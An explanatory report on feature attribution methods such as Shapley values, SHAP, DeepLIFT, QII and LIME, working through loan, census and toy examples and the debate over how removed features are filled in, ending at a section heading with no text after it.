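# Shapley values, DeepLIFT and quantitative input influence: how they work, and why they fit tables better than text, images and audio

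## What an attribution is, and how tables differ from text, images and audio

Feature attribution methods explain one output of a machine-learning model, such as a credit score or the label for a photograph, by dividing it among the inputs so that each input receives a number. Shapley values, DeepLIFT and quantitative input influence (QII) are three such methods. Shapley values come from game theory, where they are used to calculate how partners should share a joint profit. DeepLIFT passes differences backwards through a neural network. QII replaces inputs with random draws from the data and measures the change in the output. Practitioners often say that such methods suit tables but do poorly on text, images and sound.

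### A refused loan

Suppose a bank uses a model to estimate the probability that an applicant will repay, and refuses anyone who scores below 0.60. The average score over past applicants is 0.70. One applicant scores 0.40 and gets a letter of refusal. An attribution for her score might look like this (the figures are invented):

| Column | Her value | Attribution |
|---|---|---|
| Monthly income | $4,100 | +0.04 |
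| Existing debt | $31,000 | −0.18 |
| Years in current job | 1 | −0.03 |
| Missed payments, past year | 2 | −0.15 |
| Age | 44 | +0.02 |

The five numbers sum to −0.30, the gap between the average score and hers. Lenders can use such a list when they refuse an applicant, because the US Equal Credit Opportunity Act requires them to send an "adverse action notice" with reasons. *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* (Chen, Covert and colleagues, 2022) cites these notices as one source of the growing demand for explanations.

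The −0.18 beside existing debt describes the effect of the applicant's debt on the model's score, relative to a comparison. Suppose the bank's model is linear and subtracts 0.009 from the score for every $1,000 of debt. The applicant owes $31,000, which is $20,000 more than the average applicant, so her debt lowers her score by 20 × 0.009 = 0.18 relative to the average. If the analyst had compared her with someone who owes nothing, the reduction would have been 31 × 0.009, or about 0.28. Both figures are correct for their comparisons. Chen and colleagues point out that the simplest attribution for a linear model, the coefficient multiplied by the value, also involves a comparison, an unstated one with zero.

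The number is therefore poor advice for the applicant. Clearing the whole debt would raise her score by 0.28, not 0.18, and in a nonlinear model both figures could be wrong. The table also doesn't show that debt causes people to default. Sarpong and Commey (2026) warn in their survey, *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, that most attribution methods measure association relative to some chosen reference, and that researchers rarely state the assumptions about how the data arose that a causal reading needs. Even methods that change an input and rerun the model intervene only on the model's input, not on the applicant's actual circumstances. A different method might also rank the columns differently. Sarpong and Commey cite a comparison by Krishna and colleagues of six methods on four tasks, in which the median rank correlation between explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5 (identical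 rankings would give 1).

Such a list can still be useful. In *Algorithmic Transparency via Quantitative Input Influence*, the paper that introduced QII, Datta, Sen and Zick trained a model on US census records to sort people into high and low incomes, a task they thought similar to credit decisions. The model put one man, "Mr. X", in the low group although he had reported capital gains of about $14,000, and only 2.1 per cent of people with gains above $10,000 belong there. QII's attribution showed that his marital status, relationship within the household and education had pushed hardest towards the low classification. Without the attribution, he might well have suspected his ethnicity or his country of origin, Vietnam.

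### Terms

A *model* here is any function that takes a list of input values and returns a number. The number it returns for a particular input is a *prediction*, even if it isn't about the future, such as a 0.9 probability that a photograph shows a dog. A *feature* is one unit of input that receives a number in the attribution. In the loan table the features are the columns, but in a photograph they could be pixels or larger patches, and someone has to decide which.

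A *local* explanation concerns one prediction, and a *global* explanation concerns the model as a whole. The two can differ a good deal. In the census model, Datta and colleagues found that marital status had the largest influence on average, followed by occupation. For another man, a 27-year-old who worked in fishing and had only preschool education, occupation came first and schooling had little influence. Attributions here are local, though averaging many of them can give a global picture.

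Methods also differ in how much access to the model they need. Datta and colleagues define *black-box access* as complete control over the inputs and full sight of the outputs, as in ordinary software testing. Shapley values and QII need only this access and a sample of data. DeepLIFT needs the network's weights and the activation of every neuron, which is the value that each small unit of the network computes on the way to the output. An auditor outside the company can often get black-box access but can seldom see the network's internals.

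Lecture notes from Princeton University distinguish methods that credit the parts of one input from influence functions, which estimate how a single training example affected the model's answer. This report covers only methods that credit inputs.

### The additive form

The loan table follows a pattern that all three methods share:

f(x) = φ₀ + φ₁ + φ₂ + … + φₘ

Here f(x) is the model's output for the input x, m is the number of features, φ₁ to φₘ are the attributions, and φ₀ is the *base value*, the output the method assigns when no feature values are known. In the loan example, φ₀ is 0.70.

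*A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) gives the general definition. It treats an explanation as a second, much simpler model with one switch per feature, set to 1 if the feature is present and 0 if it is absent. The simple model's output is φ₀ plus the attributions of the features whose switches are on. This should equal the real model's output when every switch is on, but will usually only approximate what the real model would do when some are off. The real model expects a value for every feature, so someone must first define what "off" means.

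The base value depends on the method. SHAP, the framework that Lundberg and Lee built on this definition, uses the model's average prediction. DeepLIFT uses the output for a chosen *baseline*, a reference input that stands for "nothing there". In an early example, *An Efficient Explanation of Individual Classifications using Game Theory* (Štrumbelj and Kononenko, 2010) explains why a model gave a Titanic passenger a 67 per cent chance of survival, starting from the 32 per cent rate for passengers generally. Being female accounts for the whole rise, while travelling third class lowers her estimated chance and being an adult lowers it slightly. These attributions add up on a logarithmic scale because the model multiplies probabilities, so it would be wrong to read them as percentage points. It helps to check which scale an attribution uses before interpreting its size.

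One number per feature is easy to read, but it can't show the effect of two features acting together. Suppose a bank model marks an applicant down only when high debt and a short time in the job occur together. That penalty belongs to the pair, but the additive form has terms only for single features, so the method has to divide the penalty between two columns. Such a joint effect is called an *interaction*, and much of the difference between methods is in how they divide it. The Shapley value divides it by averaging a feature's added effect over every order in which the features could enter.

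### What position 7 means

The seventh entry in every census record is "Relationship", and Mr. X's value is "Own-child". A reader who sees a large negative attribution for that entry knows what it refers to and can compare it with the next person's. Data in a table whose columns mean the same thing in every row is called *structured* or *tabular* data.

A particular position in an image, a text or a recording has no fixed meaning. The seventh pixel of a photograph may be sky in one picture and wallpaper in the next. If the photographer had stood half a step to the left, a viewer would see the same scene, but nearly every number in the file would be different. In the sentence "The bank refused her application for credit", the seventh word is "credit". Adding "Yesterday" at the front makes the seventh word "for" and hardly changes the meaning. In a speech recording, at the common rate of 16,000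 values a second, the seventh value is a pressure reading taken less than half a millisecond after the start. Text, images, audio and video are called *unstructured* data, although a photograph has a great deal of structure in how neighbouring values go together.

Leaving something out is also easier in a table. Most models cannot take a row with arbitrary gaps, as Lundberg and Lee note, so the analyst has to replace the removed value with another. The table itself supplies candidates, such as other applicants' debts, which are real and in the same units. A serious problem is that a borrowed debt may not make sense beside this applicant's income. A photograph offers no obvious replacement, since a black or grey patch could itself be part of the picture. Taking a word out of a sentence can make it ungrammatical, and it moves every later word up one place. Silence in a recording is itself something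 a listener hears. Researchers therefore have to devise replacements for each kind of data. Sarpong and Commey list some of them, including a blurred copy of the image and a paraphrase of the sentence.

Images also usually have far more inputs than table rows. Mr. X's record has 13 columns, while even a small colour photograph of 64 by 64 pixels has 12,288 numbers, which is too many for a reader to want a list of their attributions.

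The usual remedy is to explain the prediction in terms of larger parts than the model works with. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, built this into LIME, a method often compared with Shapley values. LIME switches off random subsets of an input's parts, runs the model on each altered copy, and fits a linear formula to the results, giving more weight to the copies closest to the original. The formula's coefficients are the attributions.

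LIME divides a text into words, even if the classifier works on long vectors of numbers that represent those words. It divides an image into super-pixels, which are connected patches of similar colour, and greys out a patch to remove it. This makes the list of parts short and readable, but it also limits what the list can express. Ribeiro and colleagues give the example of a model that labels sepia-toned photographs "retro". No selection of patches explains the label, because the tint is in all of them. An analyst can usually take a table's columns as they are, but has to choose the parts of a photograph before computing an attribution, and that choice can rule out the right answer.

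### From sharing profits to explaining predictions

Lloyd Shapley published his rule for dividing the proceeds of a cooperative game in 1953. *Analysis of regression in game theory approach* (Lipovetsky and Conklin, 2001) used it to measure the relative importance of predictors in a regression when the predictors are correlated and the ordinary coefficients mislead. Lundberg and Lee later called the results Shapley regression values. Štrumbelj and Kononenko applied the rule to single predictions of any classifier and used sampling to make it practical to compute. QII followed in 2016, with a sampling scheme for Shapley values that Lundberg and Lee judged nearly identical to theirs, inside a broader framework that also covers groups of people and differences between groups. DeepLIFT came from research on neural networks and has two versions, presented in *Not Just A Black Box* (Shrikumar,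 Greenside and colleagues, 2016) and *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences* (Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje, 2017). *An unexpected unity among methods for interpreting model predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2016) began to unify these methods. Lundberg and Lee's 2017 SHAP paper completed the unification by showing that LIME, DeepLIFT, layer-wise relevance propagation (an older method of passing scores back through a network), Shapley regression values, Shapley sampling and QII all produce explanations of the additive form.

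These methods belong to one family but need different things from the data, so the general claim that they fit tables better is too coarse. *Deep Model Explainability*, a chapter of an online textbook on credit scoring, makes one version of that claim. It describes TreeSHAP, a fast way of computing Shapley values for models made of decision trees, as the main method, and notes that it does not apply to deep networks that process documents or satellite images. Kernel SHAP, which works on any model, would apply in principle but takes too long when the input has hundreds of thousands of pixels or thousands of word fragments. A faster computer would help with that problem, but not with the objections that a pixel has no fixed meaning or that nobody can say what a missing word is.

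The first experiments with QII support the claim that these methods fit tables better, but those with DeepLIFT count against it. Datta and colleagues tested QII on two survey tables. One was the census data, and the other came from a youth survey and had columns such as age, race, region and history of drug use. Neither DeepLIFT paper used a table. The 2016 version tested the method on small photographs in 200 classes and on DNA sequences, and the 2017 version tested it on handwritten digits and simulated DNA. DeepLIFT is still used in genomics. For example, *Tutorial A3 Deep LIFT SHAP*, in tangermeme's documentation, applies a descendant of it to a sequence of 2,000 characters.

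Two of those data sets have something close to a natural blank, so they are weaker counterexamples than they first appear. The digits stand on a uniform background, so Shrikumar and colleagues could use an image of all zeros as the baseline, meaning "no ink". For DNA they used the background frequencies of the four letters. But position 7 has no fixed meaning in their DNA, just as it has none in a sentence, because they planted the patterns to be detected at random places in each sequence. A fixed meaning for each position and a sensible way to leave an input out are therefore separate properties, and DeepLIFT's DNA experiments had only the second. The photographs used in 2016 had neither, and for those Shrikumar and colleagues gave heat maps to compare by eye, with no numerical test.

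## The Shapley value: sharing an output among the inputs

The Shapley value of a feature is the average change in the model's output when that feature is added, taken over all the orders in which the features could be added. Computing it requires an output for every coalition, which is a subset of features treated as present while the rest are treated as removed. The value function, v, gives these outputs. The two games below, which Lundberg and Lee used in their SHAP paper, need no stand-ins for removed values because their rules already give an output for every coalition.

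### Two small games

A sickness score is 5 for a patient with only a fever or only a cough, 2 for a patient with both, and 0 for a patient with neither. For a patient with both symptoms, adding the fever first raises the score from 0 to 5, and adding the cough then lowers it to 2, so the fever contributes 5 and the cough −3. In the opposite order, the cough contributes 5 and the fever −3. Each symptom's average contribution is (5 − 3)/2 = 1, and the two averages sum to the patient's score of 2.

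In the other game, three men answer quiz questions and win as many dollars as the best of them has right answers. A gets 5 right, B gets 4 and C gets none, so they win $5. Three players can join in six orders:

| Order of joining | A adds | B adds | C adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| A, C, B | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| B, A, C | 1 | 4 | 0 |
| B, C, A | 1 | 4 | 0 |
| C, A, B | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| C, B, A | 1 | 4 | 0 |
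| Average | 3 | 2 | 0 |

Although the group would have won just as much without B, he gets $2, because he arrives before A in half the orders and brings in $4 each time.

For m features the calculation is

φᵢ = (1/m!) × Σ [v(P ∪ {i}) − v(P)]

where the sum runs over all m! orders and P is the set of features ahead of feature i in each order. Many orders repeat the same comparison. A adds $1 after "B, C" and also after "C, B", for example. Grouping the repeats turns the average over orders into a weighted sum over coalitions:

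φᵢ = Σ [|S|! (m − |S| − 1)! / m!] × [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)]

The sum runs over every coalition S that lacks feature i, and |S| is the number of features in S. Sarpong and Commey derive the weight by counting. The members of S can be arranged in |S|! ways before feature i, and the remaining features in (m − |S| − 1)! ways after it. Dividing the product of these counts by m! gives the share of orders in which exactly the members of S precede i. Datta and colleagues describe the same weights as the result of picking a size from 0 to m − 1, each with equal chance, and then picking a coalition of that size at random.

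In the five-column loan table, each coalition size therefore has a total weight of 1/5. The empty coalition gets the whole 1/5 for size zero, while the six coalitions of two other columns get 1/30 each. A column's effect on its own and its effect as the last to arrive each have a weight of 1/5, so they count for a lot. The Banzhaf value, a rival measure from the study of voting power, weights all coalitions equally, but the inputs' Banzhaf values need not add up to the output. If a model outputs 1 only when three features are all present, and 0 otherwise, each feature has a Shapley value of 1/3 but a Banzhaf value of 1/4, so the Banzhaf values add up to only 3/4.

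### What people answered

Lundberg and Lee put the sickness game to 30 people and the quiz game to 52, recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online market for small paid tasks. The participants read the rules, then divided the sickness score among the symptoms or the quiz money among the men. Lundberg and Lee assumed that a good explanation should match the one given by people who understand the model. They compared the most common answer in each game with the methods' attributions, and found much stronger agreement with SHAP than with LIME or DeepLIFT. They included the quiz game because DeepLIFT can be applied to it and was known to have difficulty with functions that take a maximum.

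LIME's linear formula may not reproduce the prediction here. An ordinary least-squares fit to the four sickness scores, without LIME's extra weight on nearby cases, gives each symptom a coefficient of 1, equal to its Shapley value. But the fit's intercept is 2 instead of 0, so it predicts 4 for the patient whose score is 2.

The study is modest evidence because both games are tiny and participants may have disagreed a good deal even though one answer was the most common. They also knew the rules, which users of a real model usually don't. Agreement in these games suggests that people find the Shapley division fair, but not that the numbers help anyone understand an unfamiliar model. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues, 2020) cites an experiment by Weerts and colleagues that found no evidence that SHAP helped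 users judge whether predictions were correct.

### The axioms

The main argument for the Shapley value is a theorem. Shapley showed that his formula is the only one that meets four conditions for every value function, taking v as 0 when no feature is present:

- *Efficiency*: the attributions sum to the output with all features present.
- *Symmetry*: two features that add the same amount to every coalition containing neither of them get equal attributions.
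- *Dummy*: a feature that adds nothing to any coalition gets 0.
- *Additivity*: if one value function is the sum of two others, each feature's attribution is the sum of its attributions in those two.

The proof, which Sarpong and Commey outline, starts with the simplest games, whose value is a fixed amount when every feature in a certain group is present and 0 otherwise. Features outside the group are dummies and get 0. By symmetry and efficiency, the features in the group split the amount equally. Any value function is a sum of such games, so by additivity each feature's share is the sum of its shares in them. The sickness game is the sum of three: 5 for fever, 5 for cough, and −8 for having both. The fever gets its own 5 and half of the −8, which makes 1.

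Additivity is the condition people doubt most. Kumar and colleagues quote a game theory textbook by Osborne and Rubinstein that calls it "mathematically convenient". Without it, one could, for example, split the output equally among all the features that aren't dummies, which would give the quiz players $2.50, $2.50 and $0. Datta and colleagues use the Shapley value in QII but say that additivity "makes little intuitive sense" there. It would mean, for instance, that multiplying the measured quantity by a constant multiplies every influence by that constant, which they find hard to justify.

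That example doesn't seem worrying, because if a bank restates its scores in percentage points, every attribution should grow a hundredfold. Additivity also suits models that are themselves sums or averages. A random forest averages the outputs of many decision trees, so it is reasonable for its attributions to be the average of the trees' attributions. It is harder to explain why the sum of two unrelated games should matter.

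Datta and colleagues answer their own doubt with a theorem that H. Peyton Young proved in 1985. Young kept efficiency and symmetry but replaced additivity and the dummy condition with *monotonicity*. This requires that if a feature adds at least as much to every coalition in one game as in another, its attribution in the first game is at least as large as in the second. Only the Shapley value meets these three conditions. Suppose A had answered 9 questions instead of 5. B would still add $4 before A arrives and nothing afterwards, so by monotonicity his share cannot change, and the Shapley value keeps it at $2. An equal split would raise his share from $2.50 to $4.50 even though he did nothing different. Young's conditions therefore imply additivity, so anyone who objects to additivity also has to object to at least one of them.

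Lundberg and Lee restated the result for additive explanations. They required *local accuracy* (the base value and the attributions sum to the prediction), *missingness* (a feature absent from the input gets 0) and *consistency*. Consistency is Young's monotonicity applied to models. If a model changes so that a feature contributes at least as much as before, regardless of which other features are present, its attribution must not fall. They proved that only the Shapley values have all three properties, and concluded that any other additive method breaks local accuracy or consistency.

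They also claim that Young's remaining condition, symmetry, is redundant in their setting. As written, their three properties are not enough without it. For example, a rule that always adds the fever first gives it 5 and the cough −3. These numbers sum to the score, and each symptom's number rises whenever it adds more to every coalition, so the rule has all three properties. Symmetry excludes this rule because it requires equal numbers for symptoms that affect the score identically, as these two do.

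### What is unique and what is not

All these theorems begin with a value function that someone has already chosen. Once v is fixed, the axioms single out one way of sharing the output, but they give no help in choosing v. Merrick and Taly (2019), in *The Explanation Game*, show how much this matters with a model that recommends applicants to a moving company. The model hires every man and no women. In their invented data 90 per cent of applicants are men, half of all applicants can lift heavy loads, and everyone who can is a man. For a man who lifts well, four methods based on the Shapley value give these exact results:

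| Method | Being male | Lifting ability |
|---|---|---|
| SHAP, as defined in 2017 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Kernel SHAP | 0.10 | 0.00 |
| QII | 0.10 | 0.00 |
| Štrumbelj and Kononenko's method | 0.50 | 0.00 |

The model ignores lifting ability, yet the SHAP row gives that feature half the credit. SHAP's original definition defines a coalition's value as the model's average output among people who share the known values. All the good lifters are men, so learning that an applicant lifts well raises that average from 0.90 to 1, just as learning that he is male does. Because lifting ability changes a coalition's value, giving it credit doesn't break the dummy axiom. The 0.50 in the last row comes from comparing the applicant with a group that is half men, regardless of the actual proportion. An auditor looking for sex discrimination could badly misread the SHAP row as showing that the model relies on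 both features equally.

### What one number per feature hides

The patient's fever and cough each have an attribution of 1, as they would under a simpler score that gives one point for each symptom. Yet curing the fever would raise the original score from 2 to 5 and lower the simpler one from 2 to 1. The attributions are the same because the Shapley value divides the effect of the symptoms' interaction between them.

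For two features the interaction is the output with both, minus the output with each alone, plus the output with neither: 2 − 5 − 5 + 0 = −8. With more features, the interaction between features i and j can depend on which others are present:

Δᵢⱼ(S) = v(S ∪ {i, j}) − v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S ∪ {j}) + v(S)

The *Shapley interaction index* of the pair is a weighted average of this quantity over all coalitions S of the other features. The weight is |S|! (m − |S| − 2)! / (m − 1)!, which is the ordinary Shapley weight in a game where the pair joins as one player. For A and B in the quiz, the index is −4 because B's $4 duplicates part of A's $5. A positive index means that two features add more together than they do separately.

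These indices and ordinary Shapley values don't generally add up to the score. In the sickness game, 1 + 1 − 8 is −6, but the score is 2. Sarpong and Commey describe an alternative by Dhamdhere and colleagues, the Shapley–Taylor index, which gives numbers to groups of features up to a size the analyst picks. With pairs allowed, the fever gets 5, the cough 5 and the pair −8, which add up to 2. The explanation is more informative but longer, because a table with 13 columns has 78 pairs.

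### Products, copies and necessary causes

Kumar and colleagues argue that Shapley values are easy to interpret only when the model is additive. In a linear model with independent features, the simple calculation used for the refused applicant's debt gives the Shapley value. They contrast this with a model that multiplies independent features whose averages are all zero. Removing any feature brings the average output to zero, so every feature gets an equal share, whatever its value. If the inputs are 10 and 0.1, the output is 1 and each gets 0.5. But raising the 10 by one unit changes the output by 0.1, while raising the 0.1 by one unit changes it by 10. Equal shares are therefore a fair measure of how removing each input affects the output, but they don't show which input to change.

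The choice of columns can also change the result. Suppose the output rises by 6 when both income and debt are known, and doesn't change otherwise. Income and debt each get 3. Now suppose the table also lists the same debt in euros, and the value function treats knowing either debt column as knowing both. Income then gets 4 and each debt column gets 1, so debt's total credit falls from 3 to 2, although the model still gives every real applicant the same score. Kumar and colleagues point out that two fairness audits of effectively the same model could disagree for this reason.

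Frye and colleagues proposed giving up symmetry and using only orders in which causes come before their effects. A euro column calculated from the dollar column would then get no credit. Kumar and colleagues reply that the attribution then depends on how much the analyst knows about causes, which they consider a significant limitation.

They also give the example of a beetle whose wings grow long at a certain temperature if it has either of two mutations. If a beetle has both mutations, people explaining its long wings would mention the temperature, because it was necessary and neither mutation was. Kumar and colleagues think that dividing the credit additively conflicts with this way of explaining. But the temperature gets more credit than they suggest. Its Shapley value is 2/3, and each mutation's is 1/6. These are the same proportions as in the table with duplicated debt, because the two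 games have the same structure. The larger share seems sensible for the temperature, but income seems to get it only because debt was duplicated, and the value function doesn't distinguish the two cases.

### Credit for irrelevant features

Marques-Silva and Huang (2023), in *Explainability is NOT a Game*, make a broader objection based on formal logic. They look for sets of features whose values guarantee the prediction, but would no longer do so if any feature were dropped. A feature is relevant if it belongs to at least one such set, and irrelevant otherwise.

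Their main example has four features, each 0 or 1. The model outputs 1 when feature 1 is 0 and exactly one of the other three is 1. When all four are 0, the output is 0. The zeros in features 2, 3 and 4 guarantee this whatever feature 1 is, and changing any one of them would change the output, so feature 1 is irrelevant. Yet feature 1 has the largest Shapley value, 0.17, while the others have −0.12 each.

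The calculation gives each coalition the average output over all inputs that share its values. That average is 3/16 when nothing is known, and it doubles once feature 1 is known to be 0, because the model outputs 1 only when feature 1 is 0. The 0.17 is therefore a push towards 1, which the model didn't output. A reader who checks the signs can understand this, but one who ranks features by absolute value will be misled. Marques-Silva and Huang reject the sign as a defence because feature 1 plays no part in producing or changing this prediction.

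They also checked all 65,534 functions of four such features that don't always give the same output. In 99.67 per cent of them, at least one input gives an irrelevant feature a Shapley value other than zero. In 11.65 per cent, an irrelevant feature gets a larger number than a relevant one with the same sign, so a difference in sign doesn't explain every case. But a function counts towards these percentages if even one of its 16 possible inputs shows the problem. The worst failure, in which an irrelevant feature gets the largest number of all, appears in 1.90 per cent of functions but for only 1,664 of about a million inputs, or 0.16 per cent. The count also treats every function as equally likely, although trained models are more likely to compute some functions than others. *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) extends the examples to functions with any number of such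 features, but this doesn't establish how often they arise in practice.

*Refutation of Shapley Values for XAI* (2023) rejects the defence that the Shapley value was only ever meant to measure average effect, which is different from logical relevance. For a single classifier, the Shapley value can be 0 for a feature of paramount importance and largest for one that is useless for explaining the prediction. This contradicts Štrumbelj and Kononenko's assurance that a feature with no influence on the prediction gets 0. It is a good objection to their wording, which many users would take at face value, but the dummy axiom still holds because feature 1 does change the averages on which the game is built.

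The critics later moved towards Merrick and Taly's diagnosis. *Towards trustable SHAP scores* (2024) traces the faults to the value function and lists properties that a better one should have. *The Explanation Game – Rekindled* (2025) rejects existing SHAP scores where rigour matters most, but keeps Shapley's sharing rule with a new value function. In the example, a new value function could make a coalition worth 1 if its values guarantee the prediction and 0 if they don't. Features 2, 3 and 4 would then get 1/3 each, and feature 1 would get 0.

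*Axiomatic Aggregations of Abductive Explanations* (2023) replaces the Shapley value itself with indices from the study of voting. These score features directly from the smallest sets that guarantee the prediction, whereas the Shapley formula also needs the values of larger coalitions. The value functions proposed for use with the Shapley formula are at least as hard to compute as those they would replace, according to *Towards trustable SHAP scores*.

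## What it means to remove a feature

Most models can't score a row with gaps, so a value function needs a rule for filling in the removed features. Sarpong and Commey say the value function is often the most consequential choice in Shapley-based attribution. Merrick and Taly's methods disagreed about the moving company because they filled the gaps differently.

### Three value functions

Let S be the features that stay and R the features that the analyst removes. Write xₛ for the values that stay, and E for an average. The three usual value functions are:

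- *Fixed baseline*: v(S) = f(xₛ, bᵣ). The removed features take their values from b, a single reference row.
- *Marginal removal*: v(S) = E[f(xₛ, Xᵣ)]. The removed features take their values from random rows of background data, whatever xₛ is.
- *Conditional removal*: v(S) = E[f(xₛ, Xᵣ) | Xₛ = xₛ]. The removed features take their values only from rows in which the other features equal xₛ.

Suppose the analyst removes the refused applicant's income and keeps her debt of $31,000. With a fixed baseline, the analyst might replace her income with $5,000 a month. For marginal removal, the analyst runs the model with the incomes of many past applicants and averages the scores. For conditional removal, the analyst uses only the incomes of applicants who also owe about $31,000. If people with large debts tend to earn more, these incomes will be higher on average than those used in marginal removal.

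Marginal removal takes all the replacement values from the same row, so they fit one another even if they don't fit the values that stay. QII instead draws each column's replacement separately. Many papers call marginal removal *interventional* or *off-manifold*, and conditional removal *observational* or *on-manifold*. The manifold is the part of the input space where real data lie.

### Two columns that always agree

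Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, give an example small enough to work by hand. A table has two columns that are always equal, both 0 in half the rows and both 1 in the other half. The model is f = x₁, so it reads only the first column. For the input (1, 1), the value functions give:

| Value function | Neither known | Column 1 known | Column 2 known | Both known | Attributions |
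|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline (0, 0) | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | (1, 0) |
| Marginal removal | ½ | 1 | ½ | 1 | (½, 0) |
| Conditional removal | ½ | 1 | 1 | 1 | (¼, ¼) |

The baseline attributions sum to 1, the difference between the output being explained and the output for (0, 0), which is 0. The others sum to ½, the difference between the output being explained and the average output.

The rows for marginal and conditional removal differ in one entry. When only column 2 is known, marginal removal fills column 1 with 0 half the time, so the average output stays at ½. Conditional removal uses only rows whose second column is 1, and their first column is also 1, so the output rises to 1. Under conditional removal, column 2 therefore adds ½ when it comes first and nothing when it comes second, which averages to ¼. Column 1 gets ¼ for the same reason.

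Like lifting ability in the moving company, column 2 gets credit for revealing another column, although the model never uses column 2. Some researchers think the equal split is right. *Asymmetric Shapley values* (2019), for instance, interprets the symmetry axiom as requiring equal credit for features that are equally informative about the prediction, as these two columns are.

Both the fixed baseline and marginal removal require the model's output for (1, 0), a row that never occurs. This is harmless for f = x₁. But suppose another model gives the same outputs for the two real rows, 0 for (0, 1), and 5 for (1, 0). Training could easily leave this error in place because (1, 0) is not in the training data. When only column 1 is known, marginal removal averages 5 and 1 to get 3, and the attributions become (1.5, −1). Conditional removal still gives (¼, ¼) because it never uses the output for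 (1, 0).

Marginal removal can give different explanations for two models that behave identically on all real data, while conditional removal can't distinguish them. Much of the dispute is about which fault is worse.

### What the SHAP paper defines and what the software computes

Lundberg and Lee define SHAP values by conditional removal and then simplify the calculation in two steps:

E[f(X) | Xₛ = xₛ] ≈ E[f(xₛ, Xᵣ)] ≈ f(xₛ, E[Xᵣ])

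The first step turns conditional removal into marginal removal by assuming that the features are independent. The second turns marginal removal into a fixed baseline of column averages by assuming that the model is linear. In the two-column example the model is linear, so using the average row (½, ½) as the baseline gives the same attributions as marginal removal, which are (½, 0). But the columns are completely dependent, so the first step changes the attributions.

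Kernel SHAP uses marginal removal, but TreeSHAP's method has changed over time. Lundberg told Sundararajan and Najmi by email that the early version assumed "the distribution generated by the tree", which is neither marginal nor conditional removal. Janzing and colleagues noted in 2019 that the software had since changed, and *Unifying local and global model explanations by functional decomposition* (2022) describes the 2020 version as using marginal removal. A user who applies the 2017 paper's definition to the software's numbers can therefore misread them, for instance by taking a zero to mean that a column carries no information about the score.

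### The case against conditional removal

Janzing and colleagues think the definition was wrong and the approximation is the correct way to remove a feature. They distinguish an applicant's actual debt from the number in the debt field of the bank's form. Actual debt is correlated with income, age and much else, but if a clerk types a different number into the debt field, the income field doesn't change. They therefore recommend marginal removal, which means setting the debt field and letting the other fields vary as they usually do, to find out how the model uses the debt field. This argument doesn't require knowing what causes debt, only that the fields determine the score. They published it partly to stop others from trying to improve SHAP with better estimates of the conditional average.

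In *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, Sundararajan and Najmi (2019) trained a linear model on ten measurements from 442 diabetes patients. The fitted model used only three of the measurements, but conditional removal gave credit to the other seven as well. If a bank left a column out of its model as required, a result like this could wrongly suggest that the model still used it.

The sign of a conditional attribution can also mislead. Sundararajan and Najmi consider a table with three equally common rows, (1, 1), (1, 0) and (0, 1), and the model f = 100x + y. For the row (1, 0), y gets about +16.1. For (1, 1), it gets about −7.9, even though raising y from 0 to 1 increases the output. This happens because y is 0 only in a row where x is 1, so knowing that y is 0 implies a high output.

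Columns with many distinct values cause another problem. Suppose no past applicant shares any of the refused applicant's exact figures. Once any one of her columns is known, the only matching row is her own, so whichever column comes first gets the whole −0.30 and the others get nothing. Averaging over all orders gives each of the five columns −0.06, however the model uses them. An analyst can accept near matches instead, but Sundararajan and Najmi found that the attributions then depended on how near a match had to be, and they saw no clear way to choose that threshold.

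They prefer a fixed baseline and prove a uniqueness theorem for it, whose conditions refer to the model itself. For example, a feature that the model doesn't use gets 0, and switching a temperature column from Celsius to Fahrenheit doesn't change the attributions. If the output never falls as a feature rises, the feature's attribution must not fall either. But the theorem takes the baseline as given. In the two-column example, a baseline of (1, 1) would give attributions of (0, 0) instead of (1, 0).

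### The case against marginal removal

In *Explaining individual predictions when features are dependent*, Aas, Jullum and Løland (2019) accept Lundberg and Lee's definition but object to the approximation, which assumes that features are independent. They point out that features in real data very rarely are, and that the assumption may give "very wrong explanations" even for a linear model. In simulations with a linear model and three normally distributed features, Kernel SHAP did well when the features were independent, but every method that allowed for dependence did better once their correlation exceeded 0.05.

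Such simulations can't settle the dispute, because each side measures errors against its own definition. Aas and colleagues treated the exact conditional Shapley values as the truth. Janzing and colleagues also tested linear models, but they treated each coefficient multiplied by the feature's distance from its average as the truth. This is exactly what marginal removal gives, so they found larger errors for conditional removal. Both sets of results show how far apart the two quantities are and how well each can be estimated.

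Frye, de Mijolla and colleagues (2020) make a stronger argument in *Shapley explainability on the data manifold*, one that doesn't depend on accepting the conditional definition. Marginal removal combines values from two rows, often producing an off-distribution input, unlike anything in the training data. A neural network's output for such an input may be close to arbitrary. They illustrate this with a handwritten digit in which pixels from other digits replace the removed ones, leaving a jumble that nobody would write.

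They also built a test with a known answer. Each row had 20 features, which were noisy readings of a hidden number, either 0 or 1. In the 1 per cent of rows that were outliers, the first five features were readings of the opposite number. A standard outlier detector classified every row correctly, so a good explanation of an outlier should give those five features the largest attributions. Marginal removal failed to do this for a quarter of the outliers when noise was low, and for two-thirds at the highest noise level. Conditional removal failed far less often.

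This happens because replacing half of an ordinary row of zeros with values from a row of ones creates a new outlier, so the detector flags rows that the explanation method has made. This is strong evidence about outlier detectors, which are designed to react to values that don't belong together, but a credit model may react much less to an unusual combination of debt and income. Frye and colleagues also knew the exact distribution of their synthetic data, whereas an analyst with real data would have to estimate it.

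In another experiment, Frye and colleagues trained a network on census data to predict whether a person earned more than $50,000, then produced a second network by training it further with a penalty for depending on the sex column. The two networks made the same prediction for 98.5 per cent of the data. Marginal removal gave sex an average attribution of zero in the second network, while conditional removal gave similar explanations for both networks. They conclude that marginal removal can hide a dependence on sex.

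A defender of marginal removal could reply that zero is correct if the second network no longer uses the sex column and gets much the same information from other columns, such as relationship within the household. Whether that counts as hiding depends on which rule the bank has to follow. A rule against entering an applicant's sex into the model concerns the column, but if the rule forbids treating men and women differently, the column's attribution of zero gives no assurance that the bank's decisions comply.

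### Models built to pass an audit

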